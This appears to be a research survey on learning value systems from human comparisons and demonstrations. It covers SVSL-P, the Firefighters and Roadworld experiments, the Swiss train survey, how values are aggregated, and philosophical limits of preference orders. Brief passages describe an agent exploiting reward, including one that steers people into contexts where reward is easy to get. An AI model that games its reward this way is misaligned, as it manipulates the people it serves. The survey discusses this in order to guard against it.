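Asking people for one overall comparison and letting an algorithm infer the values behind it would take less effort. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, show how little this approach can recover. In their setting, an expert comparing two trajectories can prefer either one, call them equivalent or call them incomparable. They assume that each trajectory has a hidden score for each objective, and that the expert is more likely to answer "incomparable" when one trajectory scores higher on some objectives and lower on others.

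Under this model, even unlimited answers determine only the sum of the scores and, up to an unknown scale, how the scores conflict. With two objectives, the learner can recover the scores but cannot tell which belongs to safety and which to speed. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well, including mixtures in which no score corresponds to any objective the expert had in mind. A designer who wants to define "safety" therefore has good reason to ask about safety by name.

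In *Safe RLHF* (2024), which Drago and colleagues cite as an example of separate feedback, Dai and co-authors asked annotators to compare language model answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained a separate model on each set of comparisons. The annotators also marked individual answers as safe or unsafe. These labels gave the harm score a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

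*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends the idea of fixed standards. It gives each answer an average reward and a spread, to allow for disagreement between people. Comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread, but they can if the data also show how likely each answer is to exceed two fixed thresholds. For a value such as safety, two example drives that everyone knows could serve as the thresholds. Using the same kind of anchors for every value would make the scales less arbitrary.

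*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on labels that record how strongly an annotator prefers one answer to another, so the learned difference in reward must have the right size as well as the right sign. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can reliably find the language model people like best. Such comparisons cannot show, for example, whether people value correcting a factual error in one answer more than improving the style of another. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better answers, and report that training on these outperformed ordinal methods on benchmarks.

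Grading several values by how much people would pay for improvements puts the values in a common unit. However, richer people can pay more for the same improvement, so averaging the payments gives richer people more influence over what the designer means by "fairness".

### Inferring an agent's weights from its behaviour

Once every value has a reward function, the second stage of the companion article's method estimates how much weight a particular agent gives each value. It uses demonstrations, which are easier to collect than comparisons. The agent's reward must be a weighted sum of the value rewards, so only the weights are unknown.

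The method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with some weights and computes a policy that favours actions with higher expected returns but gives every action some probability. It then compares how often this policy and the agent take each action in each state. In terms of values, the change to each weight is proportional to

(agent's average alignment with the value) − (the policy's expected alignment with it)

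If the agent's trajectories are more sustainable than the policy's, the weight of sustainability rises. The process repeats until the two match.

In the companion article's route example, the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Suppose a driver takes the highway on 60 per cent of trips. With weights of 0.5 each, the model predicts 56 per cent. The driver's average sustainability score is −1.52, higher than the predicted −1.55, so the weight on sustainability should rise. The average efficiency score is −1.98, lower than the predicted −1.97, so the weight on efficiency should fall. If the weights must sum to one, the predictions match the driver's choices at about 0.36 for efficiency and 0.64 for sustainability.

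A driver who always takes the highway reveals much less. If this driver simply maximises the weighted total, every weight for sustainability above 0.27 explains the behaviour equally well. The method needs variation in behaviour, which can come from some randomness in the agent's choices or from the agent facing many different trade-offs.

The inference also depends heavily on restricting the reward to a few values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, without restrictions, the logarithm of each action's probability is itself a reward function that explains any such noisy behaviour perfectly. The restriction rules out this trivial answer, but the weights may then reflect anything else that influences the agent. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the example of people who seem to prefer staying at home but have childcare duties or no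 accessible transport. Similarly, a driver who avoids the highway because a child's school is in the centre would appear not to care about sustainability.

### Firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages in two simulated environments. In the first, Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. The values are "professionalism" (following good firefighting practice) and "proximity" (saving as many lives as possible, whatever the consequences). The environment has 1,200 states, described by features such as the fire's intensity, the number of occupants and the firefighter's health. Containing a fire, for example, earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity.

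For each value, the researchers drew 10,000 pairs from a pool of 9,000 trajectories of 50 steps, which mixed the actions that best served the value with random ones. They computed the grades from the true rewards and trained a neural network. They repeated the experiment ten times. To test the learned rewards, they combined the two values using six sets of weights and checked the rankings on 1,000 random pairs. The learned and true rewards agreed on 98.7 to 99.5 per cent of pairs.

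The test counts two trajectories as equally good if their scores differ by no more than 0.04. This makes indifference non-transitive, so the test checks a semiorder, whereas the theory defines a value system as a weak order. The tolerance affected fewer than 7 per cent of the comparisons, so it probably makes little difference to the results.

The network was helped by having its outputs limited to the range of the true rewards, −1 to 1, which a designer working with real people would not know. Proposition 3 gives no guarantee here, because the rewards are not linear in the features and all trajectories have the same length. For example, the indicators for the agent's actions add up to 50 in every trajectory, which rules out the required rank.

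Using the learned rewards, the algorithm recovered every weight to within 0.002 of its true value, and the resulting value systems ranked at least 99 per cent of random pairs correctly. These simulated agents chose their actions with some randomness, which is the favourable case. The algorithm received the agents' exact policies instead of a sample of their trajectories, so the experiment does not show how many demonstrations the method would need.

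One of the true rewards looks wrong. Evacuating people is supposed to be less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the printed formula subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter's knowledge is good. If the code uses the same formula, the network learned this mistake, because the formula produced the grades. Firefighters who compared two evacuations themselves would probably have corrected it.

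### Roadworld

The second environment, Roadworld, uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments as states. Agents drive to a destination and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The true rewards for these values are the negatives of fuel use, a discomfort cost that is higher on faster roads, and travel time. Training used 7,000 graded comparisons for each value, from a pool of 2,500 trajectories. The learned rewards ranked every test pair correctly for all ten sets of weights.

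This task was much easier because the learner received fuel use, discomfort and travel time as inputs and only had to match each one to a value. The model also required the weights on these inputs to be non-negative and sum to one, which fixed their scale in advance. With linear rewards and three inputs, four well-chosen trajectories could have been enough.

Inferring the agents' weights was less successful. The table shows some of the results, with weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency in that order.

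| True weights | Recovered weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | 99.0% |

The agent in the first row does not care about sustainability, yet the method gives sustainability a weight of about 0.15. Apart from ties, the recovered weights still produce the same routes as the true ones. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain this by the correlation between the values. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time takes much the same routes as one who wants to save both. The agents' lack of randomness probably contributes, since a driver who always takes the best route reveals only that the other routes are worse.

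The error is harmless for predicting routes on the same map. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues present linear weights as a way to make an agent's priorities explicit, and someone who read these weights would misunderstand the driver's priorities. The predictions could also fail if the correlation no longer held, for example in a city where the fastest roads used the most fuel. Observing the same driver there could separate the two values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends changing the environment in this way to identify rewards, where experiments are possible.

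### Data that no additive reward fits

In both environments, all the data came from simulated agents with additive rewards, and the grades contained no errors. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover a reward function of the assumed form, but they don't test whether people's judgements about a value have that form. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run experiments with real data on sequential decisions.

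In the two-step task problem, no additive reward fits the equal-workload order. Suppose people give a grade of 0.731 to each of the four strict comparisons, in which AB or BA is fairer than AA or BB. The learner's best fit gives both actions equal rewards and predicts 0.5 for every comparison, which is right for the two ties and wrong for all four strict comparisons.

The algorithm gives no warning, because it has found the minimum of its loss. The only sign of a problem is that the loss on the strict comparisons stays at 0.693, whereas a model that fitted the grades would reach 0.582. With real judgements, a high loss could also mean that people answered carelessly or disagreed with one another. To tell these explanations apart, a designer could train a second model that scores whole trajectories without adding up rewards. If it predicts new comparisons much better than the first model,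 the judgements are consistent enough to learn from, and the state is probably missing something that people consider relevant to fairness.

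## Finding shared meanings and differing priorities in a society

When many people compare runs, two of them may disagree because they mean different things by "safety", or because they mean the same thing but care about it to different degrees. In the order-first paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow each person their own grounding but assume that the groundings within a society are nearly the same, so one social grounding can represent them all. The value weights, however, may differ widely. As evidence that priorities vary, they cite the World Values Survey, in which people from different countries hold diverging opinions.

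The paper's Definition 3.5 gives a society's value system three parts: a social grounding, L value systems based on it, and a function β that assigns each person to one of them. People with the same value system form a cluster. If L = 1, everyone has the same priorities, and at the other extreme each person is in a cluster of their own.

### Measuring agreement

The discordance between two orders over a set of trajectory pairs is the fraction of pairs they rank differently. The formula in the order-first paper only checks whether τ ≼ τ′ holds under both orders, so whether a tie conflicts with a strict preference depends on which trajectory comes first in the pair. In their 2025 paper on non-sequential choices, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead count every mismatch between a win, a tie and a loss. The example below uses that version.

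The coherence of a social order for one value is 1 minus the average discordance between that order and each person's own order for the value. The coherence of a whole grounding is the average coherence across its values.

Suppose Dana, Emil and Farah each judge which trajectory is fairer in four pairs from the two-step task problem. Dana wants equal workloads, Emil wants balanced give and take when A has received all the benefits, and Farah follows Adams's theory with A twice as capable as B. The table lists their choices.

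| Pair | Dana | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA or AB | AB | AA | AB |
| AA or BB | tie | AA | AA |
| AB or BA | tie | tie | tie |
| AB or BB | AB | AB | AB |

If Dana's order becomes the social order, its discordance is 0 with Dana, 2/4 with Emil and 1/4 with Farah. The average is 0.25, so the coherence is 0.75. Emil's order also has a coherence of 0.75. Farah's order differs from each of the other two on one pair, so its average discordance is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 and its coherence is 0.83. It is the most coherent order because it matches the majority on every pair. When everyone compares the same pairs, maximising coherence is the same as applying the Kemeny rule from voting theory, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters.

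But the social grounding also has to come from a reward vector. If the state records nothing about earlier tasks, Emil's order is the only one of the three that a Markov reward can reproduce, and no other additive order is more coherent. The learner would therefore rank AA as fairer than AB, which two of the three people reject. Low coherence can result from disagreement between people, a state that omits earlier tasks, or both.

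Two further measures concern overall priorities:

- Representativeness is 1 minus the average discordance between each person's value system and the value system of their group.
- Conciseness is the smallest discordance between the value systems of any two groups. If groups 1 and 2 disagree on 10 per cent of pairs, and every other two groups disagree on more, conciseness is 0.1.

Adding groups usually raises representativeness, since people can join a group that suits them better, but it tends to lower conciseness because some groups become nearly identical. Conciseness is undefined when there is only one group.

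### Meanings first, then groups and weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues turn these measures into an optimisation problem with two levels. The lower level looks for the reward vector with the highest coherence. The upper level then chooses the groups and their weights to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

The denominator can only vary between 1 and 2, so representativeness matters much more than conciseness, as they intend.

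It may seem simpler to learn the grounding, freeze it, and then fit the weights. The supplement to the 2025 paper has a counterexample with two values and three options, e₁, e₂ and e₃. On the first value, a person ranks e₁ above e₃ and e₃ above e₂. The second value reverses this order. Overall, the person ranks e₁ first, e₂ second and e₃ last. Two grounding functions fit both value orders perfectly:

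| Option | First grounding function | Second grounding function |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| e₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| e₃ | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |

With the first function, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which reproduce the overall order. With the second, ranking e₁ above e₂ requires the first weight to be larger, while ranking e₂ above e₃ requires the second to be larger, so no weights work. A learner that kept the second function fixed could not reproduce the overall order, even with perfect coherence.

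The two-level method avoids this by choosing, among equally coherent reward vectors, one that fits people's overall choices. The gaps between scores for "safety" therefore depend partly on how people trade safety against speed. The learned weights are not independent evidence of how much people care about safety, because the algorithm could change the gaps to make those weights fit.

### How SVSL-P works

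The order-first paper's algorithm for this problem is SVSL-P, where SVSL stands for "social value system learning". Each person's data contain pairs of trajectories with a win, tie or loss for each value and another for the person's overall preference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. **Initial fit.** The algorithm fits a reward vector, groups and weights to a fixed set of comparisons. It keeps several candidate solutions and occasionally changes one at random, for example by adding or removing a group, so that it does not settle too early on a poor solution. This step ends when representativeness and the coherence for every value reach 0.85.
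2. **Exploration.** The learning agent picks one group's weights at random, acts mostly according to its current policy for those weights, and stores what happens.
3. **Asking people.** At regular intervals, the program selects pairs of trajectories from this stored experience and shows them to a random sample of people. Each person says which trajectory is better on each value and which they prefer overall.
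4. **Reassigning people.** Everyone moves to the group whose value system best matches their overall answers. If two groups' weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, the program merges them.
5. **Updating the reward vector and weights.** Gradient descent on a Bradley-Terry loss improves the fit to both kinds of answers and pushes the groups' predictions apart. If coherence drops below the best level so far, the value comparisons count for more in the loss.
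6. **Updating the policy.** The program recalculates the rewards in its stored experience. A single neural network, which takes the weights as an input, learns a policy for every group.

Steps 2 and 6 repeat throughout training, while steps 3 to 5 run every 500 time steps in Firefighters and every 800 in the car environment.

Step 3 matters because the fixed comparisons may not cover the behaviour that a new reward encourages. If the agent finds a strange way to earn reward, people see it and can say it is unsafe.

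In step 5, the program replaces the labels 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9. This stops the rewards from growing without limit, because the loss for a pair is now lowest when the returns differ by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. But this target is the same for every strict preference, whether the person thought one trajectory was slightly or vastly safer than the other.

SVSL-P also needs many answers. With the published settings for Firefighters, 11 of the 15 simulated people each compare 300 pairs per round for 400 rounds. This makes 1.32 million comparisons, an average of 88,000 per person. Each comparison requires three answers, one overall and one for each of the two values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications need fewer queries. But they have a good argument that their questions are easier than those of earlier methods, since people only report their own priorities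 and never have to answer as if they had someone else's.

### Results in two simulated societies

The experiments use a 400-state version of the Firefighters environment and the grid world in which a car balances achievement, safety and comfort. The researchers created the people from sets of weights that led to different optimal policies under the true rewards. They found five sets in Firefighters and assigned three people to each, and 14 in the car environment, with two people each. Every person therefore had exactly the same weights as at least one other, which made these societies easier to divide into groups than a real one would be.

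The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods. SVSL uses only the fixed comparisons. PbMORL, by Mu, Luan and Jia, learns a reward vector and policies from new comparisons. It does not form groups, so the researchers assigned each person to the best of a set of evenly spaced weights. The table gives averages over ten runs, measured on comparisons kept out of the fixed training set.

| Measure | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
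|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Firefighters: coherence, professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Firefighters: coherence, proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Car: representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Car: coherence, achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Car: coherence, safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Car: coherence, comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |

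SVSL-P has a clear lead in Firefighters. In the car environment, it leads PbMORL in representativeness by only 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.013 across runs for both methods. Its advantage there is mostly in learning what safety and comfort mean. SVSL-P found four or five groups in Firefighters, where there were five, but only four to six in the car environment, where there were 14. Some of the missing groups may hardly matter, because different weights can rank nearly all the available trajectories the same way.

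A method can predict people's comparisons well and still produce terrible behaviour. A policy is on the true Pareto front if, under the true rewards, no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. For any set of weights on the values, the best learned policy usually has a lower weighted return than the best policy on the true front. In Firefighters, the largest such gap for the groups' policies averaged 0.17 for SVSL-P, 1.24 for PbMORL and 46.7 for SVSL. The best policies have returns of roughly 5 to 8, and the worst possible return is −50. SVSL's policies were therefore close to useless for some priorities, even though its value systems matched 91.5 per cent of the overall comparisons. This is strong evidence for asking people about the agent's own behaviour during training.

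On average, 47.1 per cent of the Firefighters group weights learned by SVSL-P gave policies on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8 per cent for PbMORL. Most of SVSL-P's policies missed the front, but the small shortfall suggests that they came close. In some runs, two groups with different preferences had the same policy.

The experiments do not test whether people agree on what the values mean, because every simulated person in an environment judged trajectories by the same true reward vector. A coherence of 1 was therefore possible for every value, and the 0.748 for comfort reflects the learner's error rather than disagreement about comfort. Ties may explain part of this error, because drives without bumps are equally comfortable under the true rewards, but a neural network rarely gives two drives exactly the same return. A designer who got 0.748 from real people would have to find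 out how much of the shortfall from 1 came from the learner before concluding anything about disagreement.

### Train passengers in Switzerland

The 2025 paper used data from real people, but the data covered single choices rather than sequences. In a Swiss survey, 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes, for a total of 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway, which is the time between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

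However, the passengers never said which route was more comfortable. The researchers generated the value comparisons by rule. A faster route counted as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with both fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. In the 28 per cent of cases where one route had fewer changes but the other had a shorter headway, the model could rank comfort either way. The learned grounding's coherence of 1.000 shows only that the neural networks reproduced the researchers' rules, not that passengers agree about comfort.

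With a single group, representativeness was 0.807, and nearly all the weight went to comfort. The researchers suspect that the model exploited its freedom in the 28 per cent of cases. If so, "comfort" had become partly a name for whatever explained the remaining choices. With three groups, representativeness rose to 0.845:

| Group | Average size | Weights for time, cost and comfort | Representativeness |
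|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 0.865 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 0.797 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 0.816 |

The paper's table gives a conciseness of 0.429, while the text gives 46.1 per cent as the share of preferences that differ between value systems. By either figure, the groups differ widely. The paper's index for balancing representativeness and conciseness was best with two groups, but the researchers chose three because two barely improved on one.

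The best evidence that the groups' weights reflect real priorities is that the groups differ in trip purpose, which the algorithm did not use. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but only 9 per cent of all passengers, and people on shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the cost group but only 8 per cent of all passengers. These differences also suggest that priorities depend partly on the trip, since the same person may want speed on a business trip and a low fare when going shopping.

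Other results raise doubts about the model of shared values and linear weights. A single neural network trained on everyone's choices, without any values or groups, reached a representativeness of 0.964. Its coherence was about 0.5 or lower, so it had not learned the three values. Some of its success may come from memorising individual choices. But if one function can predict most people's choices, some apparent differences in priorities may exist only because linear weights are too simple. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about linear weights and defend their method as a balance between accuracy and explanation. That defence is reasonable for a system that explains its route recommendations to passengers, but weaker for research into what passengers value.

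### When people dispute the meaning

People argue about what "fairness" means as well as how much it matters, which is an objection to a shared grounding. For example, the two uHelp communities both wanted fairness but meant different things by it.

The method can mistake a dispute over what a value means for a difference in priorities. Suppose most people share Dana's view that fairness means equal workload, so the method adopts this as the social grounding, and suppose the state records enough for a reward to represent it. The only other value is speed, and A works faster than B. Emil cares only about fairness, but he takes it to mean give and take, which here ranks the four trajectories exactly as speed does. The algorithm can therefore reproduce his preferences over them perfectly by giving speed a large weight, which would wrongly suggest that he wants the work done quickly. If A later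 became the slower worker, the algorithm would predict the wrong choices for him.

Emil's separate answers about fairness would reveal the mistake, but coherence averages over everyone. If 19 people agree with Dana and Emil is the twentieth, his discordance of 0.5 lowers coherence only to 0.975, which a designer would probably take as near-consensus. It would be safer to also report each person's discordance and check whether people with high discordance agree with one another.

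Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues anticipate the objection and give two replies. The first is that comparing people's priorities requires a common meaning, because a weight of 0.6 on fairness means little if everyone defines fairness differently. This explains why agreement would be useful, but not why we should expect it. The second is that many domains, such as medicine, do have a near-consensus. For this they cite a design for a user study to identify what bioethical principles mean, which is weak evidence that people already agree. The 2025 paper adds that people tend to share values because they acquire them from the society around them. This seems plausible for a fire service with common training, but much less so for a whole city.

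They also concede that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. As future work, the 2025 paper suggests learning a separate meaning of each value for each agent, and the order-first paper suggests "agent-based groundings". Neither explains how to compare the weights people give to values when their groundings differ.

### Guidance on combining people's values

*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) discusses what to do when people understand the same value differently. In its example, two people both rank security as the most important value, but one thinks it calls for widespread gun ownership and the other for strict gun control. Combining their views would still rank security first, but with a meaning that might suit neither of them.

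Their advice depends on the size of the disagreement. If people's interpretations of a value differ slightly, a designer can combine them into one. If the interpretations conflict, the designer should fix a single definition in advance and ask people only how important the value is. This makes the priorities comparable, but it also lets the designer decide the question people disagreed about. Abia and colleagues therefore describe some compromises. One is to combine only the values whose interpretations are similar enough and leave out the rest. Another is to accept several consensuses, one for each group that shares an interpretation. A third is to split the value, for example into "public security" and "private security".

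Splitting the label seems the best option for fairness in the task problem. "Equal workload" and "give and take" can then each have their own weak order, and Dana and Emil can agree on both orders while giving them different weights. Emil no longer appears to value speed. However, people have to answer more questions, and someone has to notice the dispute before choosing the labels.

If a designer does combine people's views, there is also a choice about how much influence outliers should have. Abia and colleagues propose choosing the result that minimises

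(d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ)^(1/p)

where dᵢ is the distance between the result and person i's view, and p is at least 1. With p = 1, this minimises the total distance, which they call utilitarian. As p grows, large distances count for more, and in the limit only the person furthest from the result matters. They call this limit Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

The formula also applies to the meaning of a single value, with discordance as the distance. Suppose nine people share Dana's order for fairness and one has Emil's, and they all judge the four pairs in the earlier table. Choosing Dana's order puts nine people at a distance of 0 and Emil at 0.5, while choosing Farah's puts all ten at 0.25. At p = 1, the formula selects Dana's order because its total distance is 0.5, against 2.5 for Farah's. In the Rawlsian limit, it selects Farah's order because the largest distance is only 0.25,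 although none of the ten people holds that view. The selection changes at p = log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

Coherence corresponds to p = 1, because maximising it minimises the average discordance. SVSL-P therefore takes a utilitarian approach to what values mean, so a small minority has little influence on the result. It accommodates minorities better on priorities, because a minority with unusual weights can form its own group and get its own policy.

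Separate policies work for route recommendations but not for decisions that bind everyone. Abia and colleagues' main example is participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on public spending. In Paris, about 6.5 per cent of the population took part in 2023, and some studies suggest that participants in such schemes tend to be wealthier. A value system that represents the whole population could help correct for this. Abia and colleagues suggest combining people's values in a utilitarian way if their views are fairly similar, and in a Rawlsian way if a minority has needs the majority would otherwise overlook, such as ramps in place of stairs.

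For decisions like these, they also recommend comparing value systems by how they rank the available actions, and choosing the one whose rankings differ least from the individuals' own. Representativeness with a single group does almost exactly this for trajectories. The advantage is that two people with different weights count as agreeing if they would make the same choices.

Instead of using a formula, people can discuss the matter and decide together, as in a citizens' assembly. Discussion can change what participants mean by "fairness", whereas a formula can only combine the meanings they started with. But Abia and colleagues warn that discussion takes a lot of time, that pressure to agree can silence dissenters, and that groups sometimes become more extreme. The outcome also depends on who attends, so a second assembly might define the same word differently.

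## What an order over behaviour leaves out of a value word's meaning

Emil took fairness to mean give and take, and his ranking of the task problem's four trajectories by fairness was the same as the ranking by speed. His "fairness" and "speed" still differ in meaning in that problem, because anyone who understands both words knows that the two rankings can differ in other cases. The order is therefore not the whole meaning of a value word.

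In the companion article, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that a value label takes on a specific meaning in a particular domain, and that they "model" this meaning with an alignment function. A model may leave out parts of the meaning, and whether those omissions matter depends on what we use the order for.

### The same word in another problem

An order over the trajectories of one MDP does not rank the trajectories of any other. With a third task, the task problem has eight trajectories, which admit 545,835 weak orders. The two-step order for fairness does not rule out any of them.

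The two-step order also fails to distinguish people who mean different things by fairness. Someone who thinks fairness means doing the same amount of work and someone who thinks it means taking turns both rank AB and BA above AA and BB. With four tasks, they disagree about AABB, which divides the work evenly without taking turns. Neither changed their mind when tasks were added, so they must have already meant different things when there were only two.

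One answer is to define fairness by features that many problems share. For example, fairness could be minus the difference between two people's workloads. This rule ranks trajectories of any length, and it applies to a hospital rota as well as to chores, provided that someone says what counts as workload in each. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) similarly uses "ecology" to refer to a route's expected CO2, which a program can estimate from the route's length and average speed. The rule and the features then give the value word its meaning and determine the order in each MDP.

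Defining a value word with a weighted list of observations works well when the relevant features are easy to measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that they often aren't. To judge whether an action is helpful, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action advanced it. To judge whether an action is universalisable, we have to imagine what would happen if everyone did it. A rule for such values has to be a procedure rather than a weighted list of observations.

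Zhi-Xuan and colleagues connect this to what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Bernard Williams made the term well known in 1985, with examples such as courage and brutality. "Good" and "preferred" are thin by comparison, since they rate something as better without describing how. Fairness seems thick, because calling a rota fair praises it and partly describes how it divides the work.

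In 1981, John McDowell argued that someone who does not share the concern behind a value concept may be unable to predict how people will apply it to new cases, because the cases may have nothing in common that can be described in neutral terms. If that is right, no list of neutral features will define fairness across different problems. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn value words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be a mystery if the cases had no pattern. The reply seems right, but a pattern that people can learn may still be too complicated for a designer to write down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned much of this pattern from human text.

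Even a good list of features can fail in a new problem if it leaves out why people care about them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that people often value one outcome because they believe it leads to another, and that a single utility number loses this structure. Suppose people rank slow drives as safer because slow cars have fewer collisions in the city. They would rank a very slow drive on a motorway as less safe because it is a hazard there, but a rule fitted to their city comparisons would still rank it as safer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for "thick models of value" that represent justifications as well as rankings, but acknowledges that such models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

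The value taxonomies of Osman and d'Inverno offer another answer. Both uHelp rules, equal workload and give and take, can sit under the broader concept of fairness, which explains why two conflicting orders share a word. But the taxonomy only records someone's judgement that these rules are kinds of fairness. It provides no test for whether a third rule is one too.

Context-dependent value systems address a different problem, because in the architecture of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues the context changes the value weights but not the grounding. In the earlier choice between the city route and the highway, a driver on a business trip might weight efficiency at 0.8 and sustainability at 0.2. The totals are then −1.84 for the city and −1.92 for the highway, so the driver takes the city route. On a leisure trip, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give −1.92 and −1.56, so the same driver takes the highway.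 "Efficiency" means the same thing on both trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest limiting the number of contexts, so that the weights do not change between 9:00 and 9:01, and leave context-dependent groundings to future work.

A designer could also let the grounding vary with context, so that "fairness" means equal workload in one community and reciprocity in another. Without some restriction on how it varies, this explains nothing, because we can combine any collection of orders into one function by treating each MDP as its own context.

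An agent that adds up its rewards across contexts, each with its own reward function, has an incentive to steer people into contexts where reward is easy to get. To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose ranking two trajectories only if both go through the same contexts at the same times, and treating all other pairs as incomparable. This gives up the completeness that Definition 3.1 requires.

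### Motives, consent and missing options

Suppose a rota shows that A did both tasks. A may have volunteered, B may have been ill on both days, or B may have bullied A into it. Most people would judge these cases differently. But if the record contains only the assignments, all three cases are the same trajectory, AA, so an order over trajectories cannot rank one case above another.

The usual remedy is to record more, such as whether the person agreed to each assignment. This gives four possible actions at each step, so the number of trajectories rises from four to 16 for two steps and from 1,024 to 1,048,576 for ten. An order over the larger set can rank a voluntary AA above an imposed one.

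The options an agent lacked are often easier to include. Amartya Sen gives the example of a person who fasts and a person who starves. Both eat nothing, but only the person fasting could have eaten. The state of an MDP normally determines which actions are possible, so the two cases can be separated by including in the state whether food is available. Including whether B is ill does the same for the rota.

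Consent is harder to capture because it depends on what would have happened if A had said no, while a program can log only that A said yes. Within a single MDP, the designer can look up the consequences of refusing in the transition function. If refusing leads to a state in which B retaliates, the order can rank the agreement as coerced. In a second MDP with the same states and actions but no retaliation, the same trajectory would be a free agreement. An order that covers both MDPs has to rank the trajectory the same way in both. Independence from transition probabilities lets one reward reproduce an order in many environments, but it is a drawback here.

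A preference order over behaviour may be unable to capture motives. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers, but only because honesty is good for business. His receipts look the same as those of a shopkeeper who is honest on principle. The two differ in what they would do if cheating were profitable, which is a fact about their policies that may never appear in their trajectories. A designer could add a state variable called "motive", but for an artificial agent a state variable is an input to the policy, whereas a motive concerns how the policy uses its inputs. If the agent gets more reward whenever the variable is set to "honest", it has one more thing to pursue and may otherwise behave as before.

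Philosophers who judge acts by their outcomes face the same objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, they now usually reply that an act's outcome is everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the motive. But a trajectory contains only what the designer put into the states and actions, and Edelman and colleagues argue that encoding people's justifications would require impractically large state spaces.

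How much of a value word's meaning an order over behaviour leaves out depends on the value. A collision injures a pedestrian just as badly whatever the robot's motive, so ranking behaviour by the number of collisions leaves out little of what "safety" means. An order for fairness can leave out a lot, because people who argue about whether a rota is fair are often arguing about who agreed to it and who had a choice.

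### Duties and permissions as rankings

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the model in their companion article fundamentally consequentialist, because it evaluates options by how well they align with values and contains no ethical imperatives. Norms can still enter through the transition function, since an agent that breaks a norm may land in a state where it is punished. The agent then weighs the expected punishment against what it gains by breaking the norm. If speeding saves time worth 3 points and carries a 10 per cent chance of a fine worth 20, the expected penalty is 2 points, so the agent speeds. This leaves out part of the meaning of "forbidden", because people who say that speeding is forbidden do not mean that it carries an expected penalty.

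It is better to rank the violation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general way to do this, in which whatever features make an act wrong under a theory of duty lower the rank of the act's outcome. An act is then permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. For instance, a theory on which acts are wrong because God forbids them becomes a ranking that places outcomes where the agent violates one of the Ten Commandments below outcomes where the agent violates none. Both versions forbid the same acts, but for different reasons. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* argues that we can convert any plausible moral theory into a ranking this way.

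The encyclopedia's main test case is Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If only the number of broken promises mattered, Abe should break his, since one broken promise is better than two. The commonsense view is that he should keep it. To match this view, the recipe gives Abe his own ranking, in which his breach counts for more than other people's.

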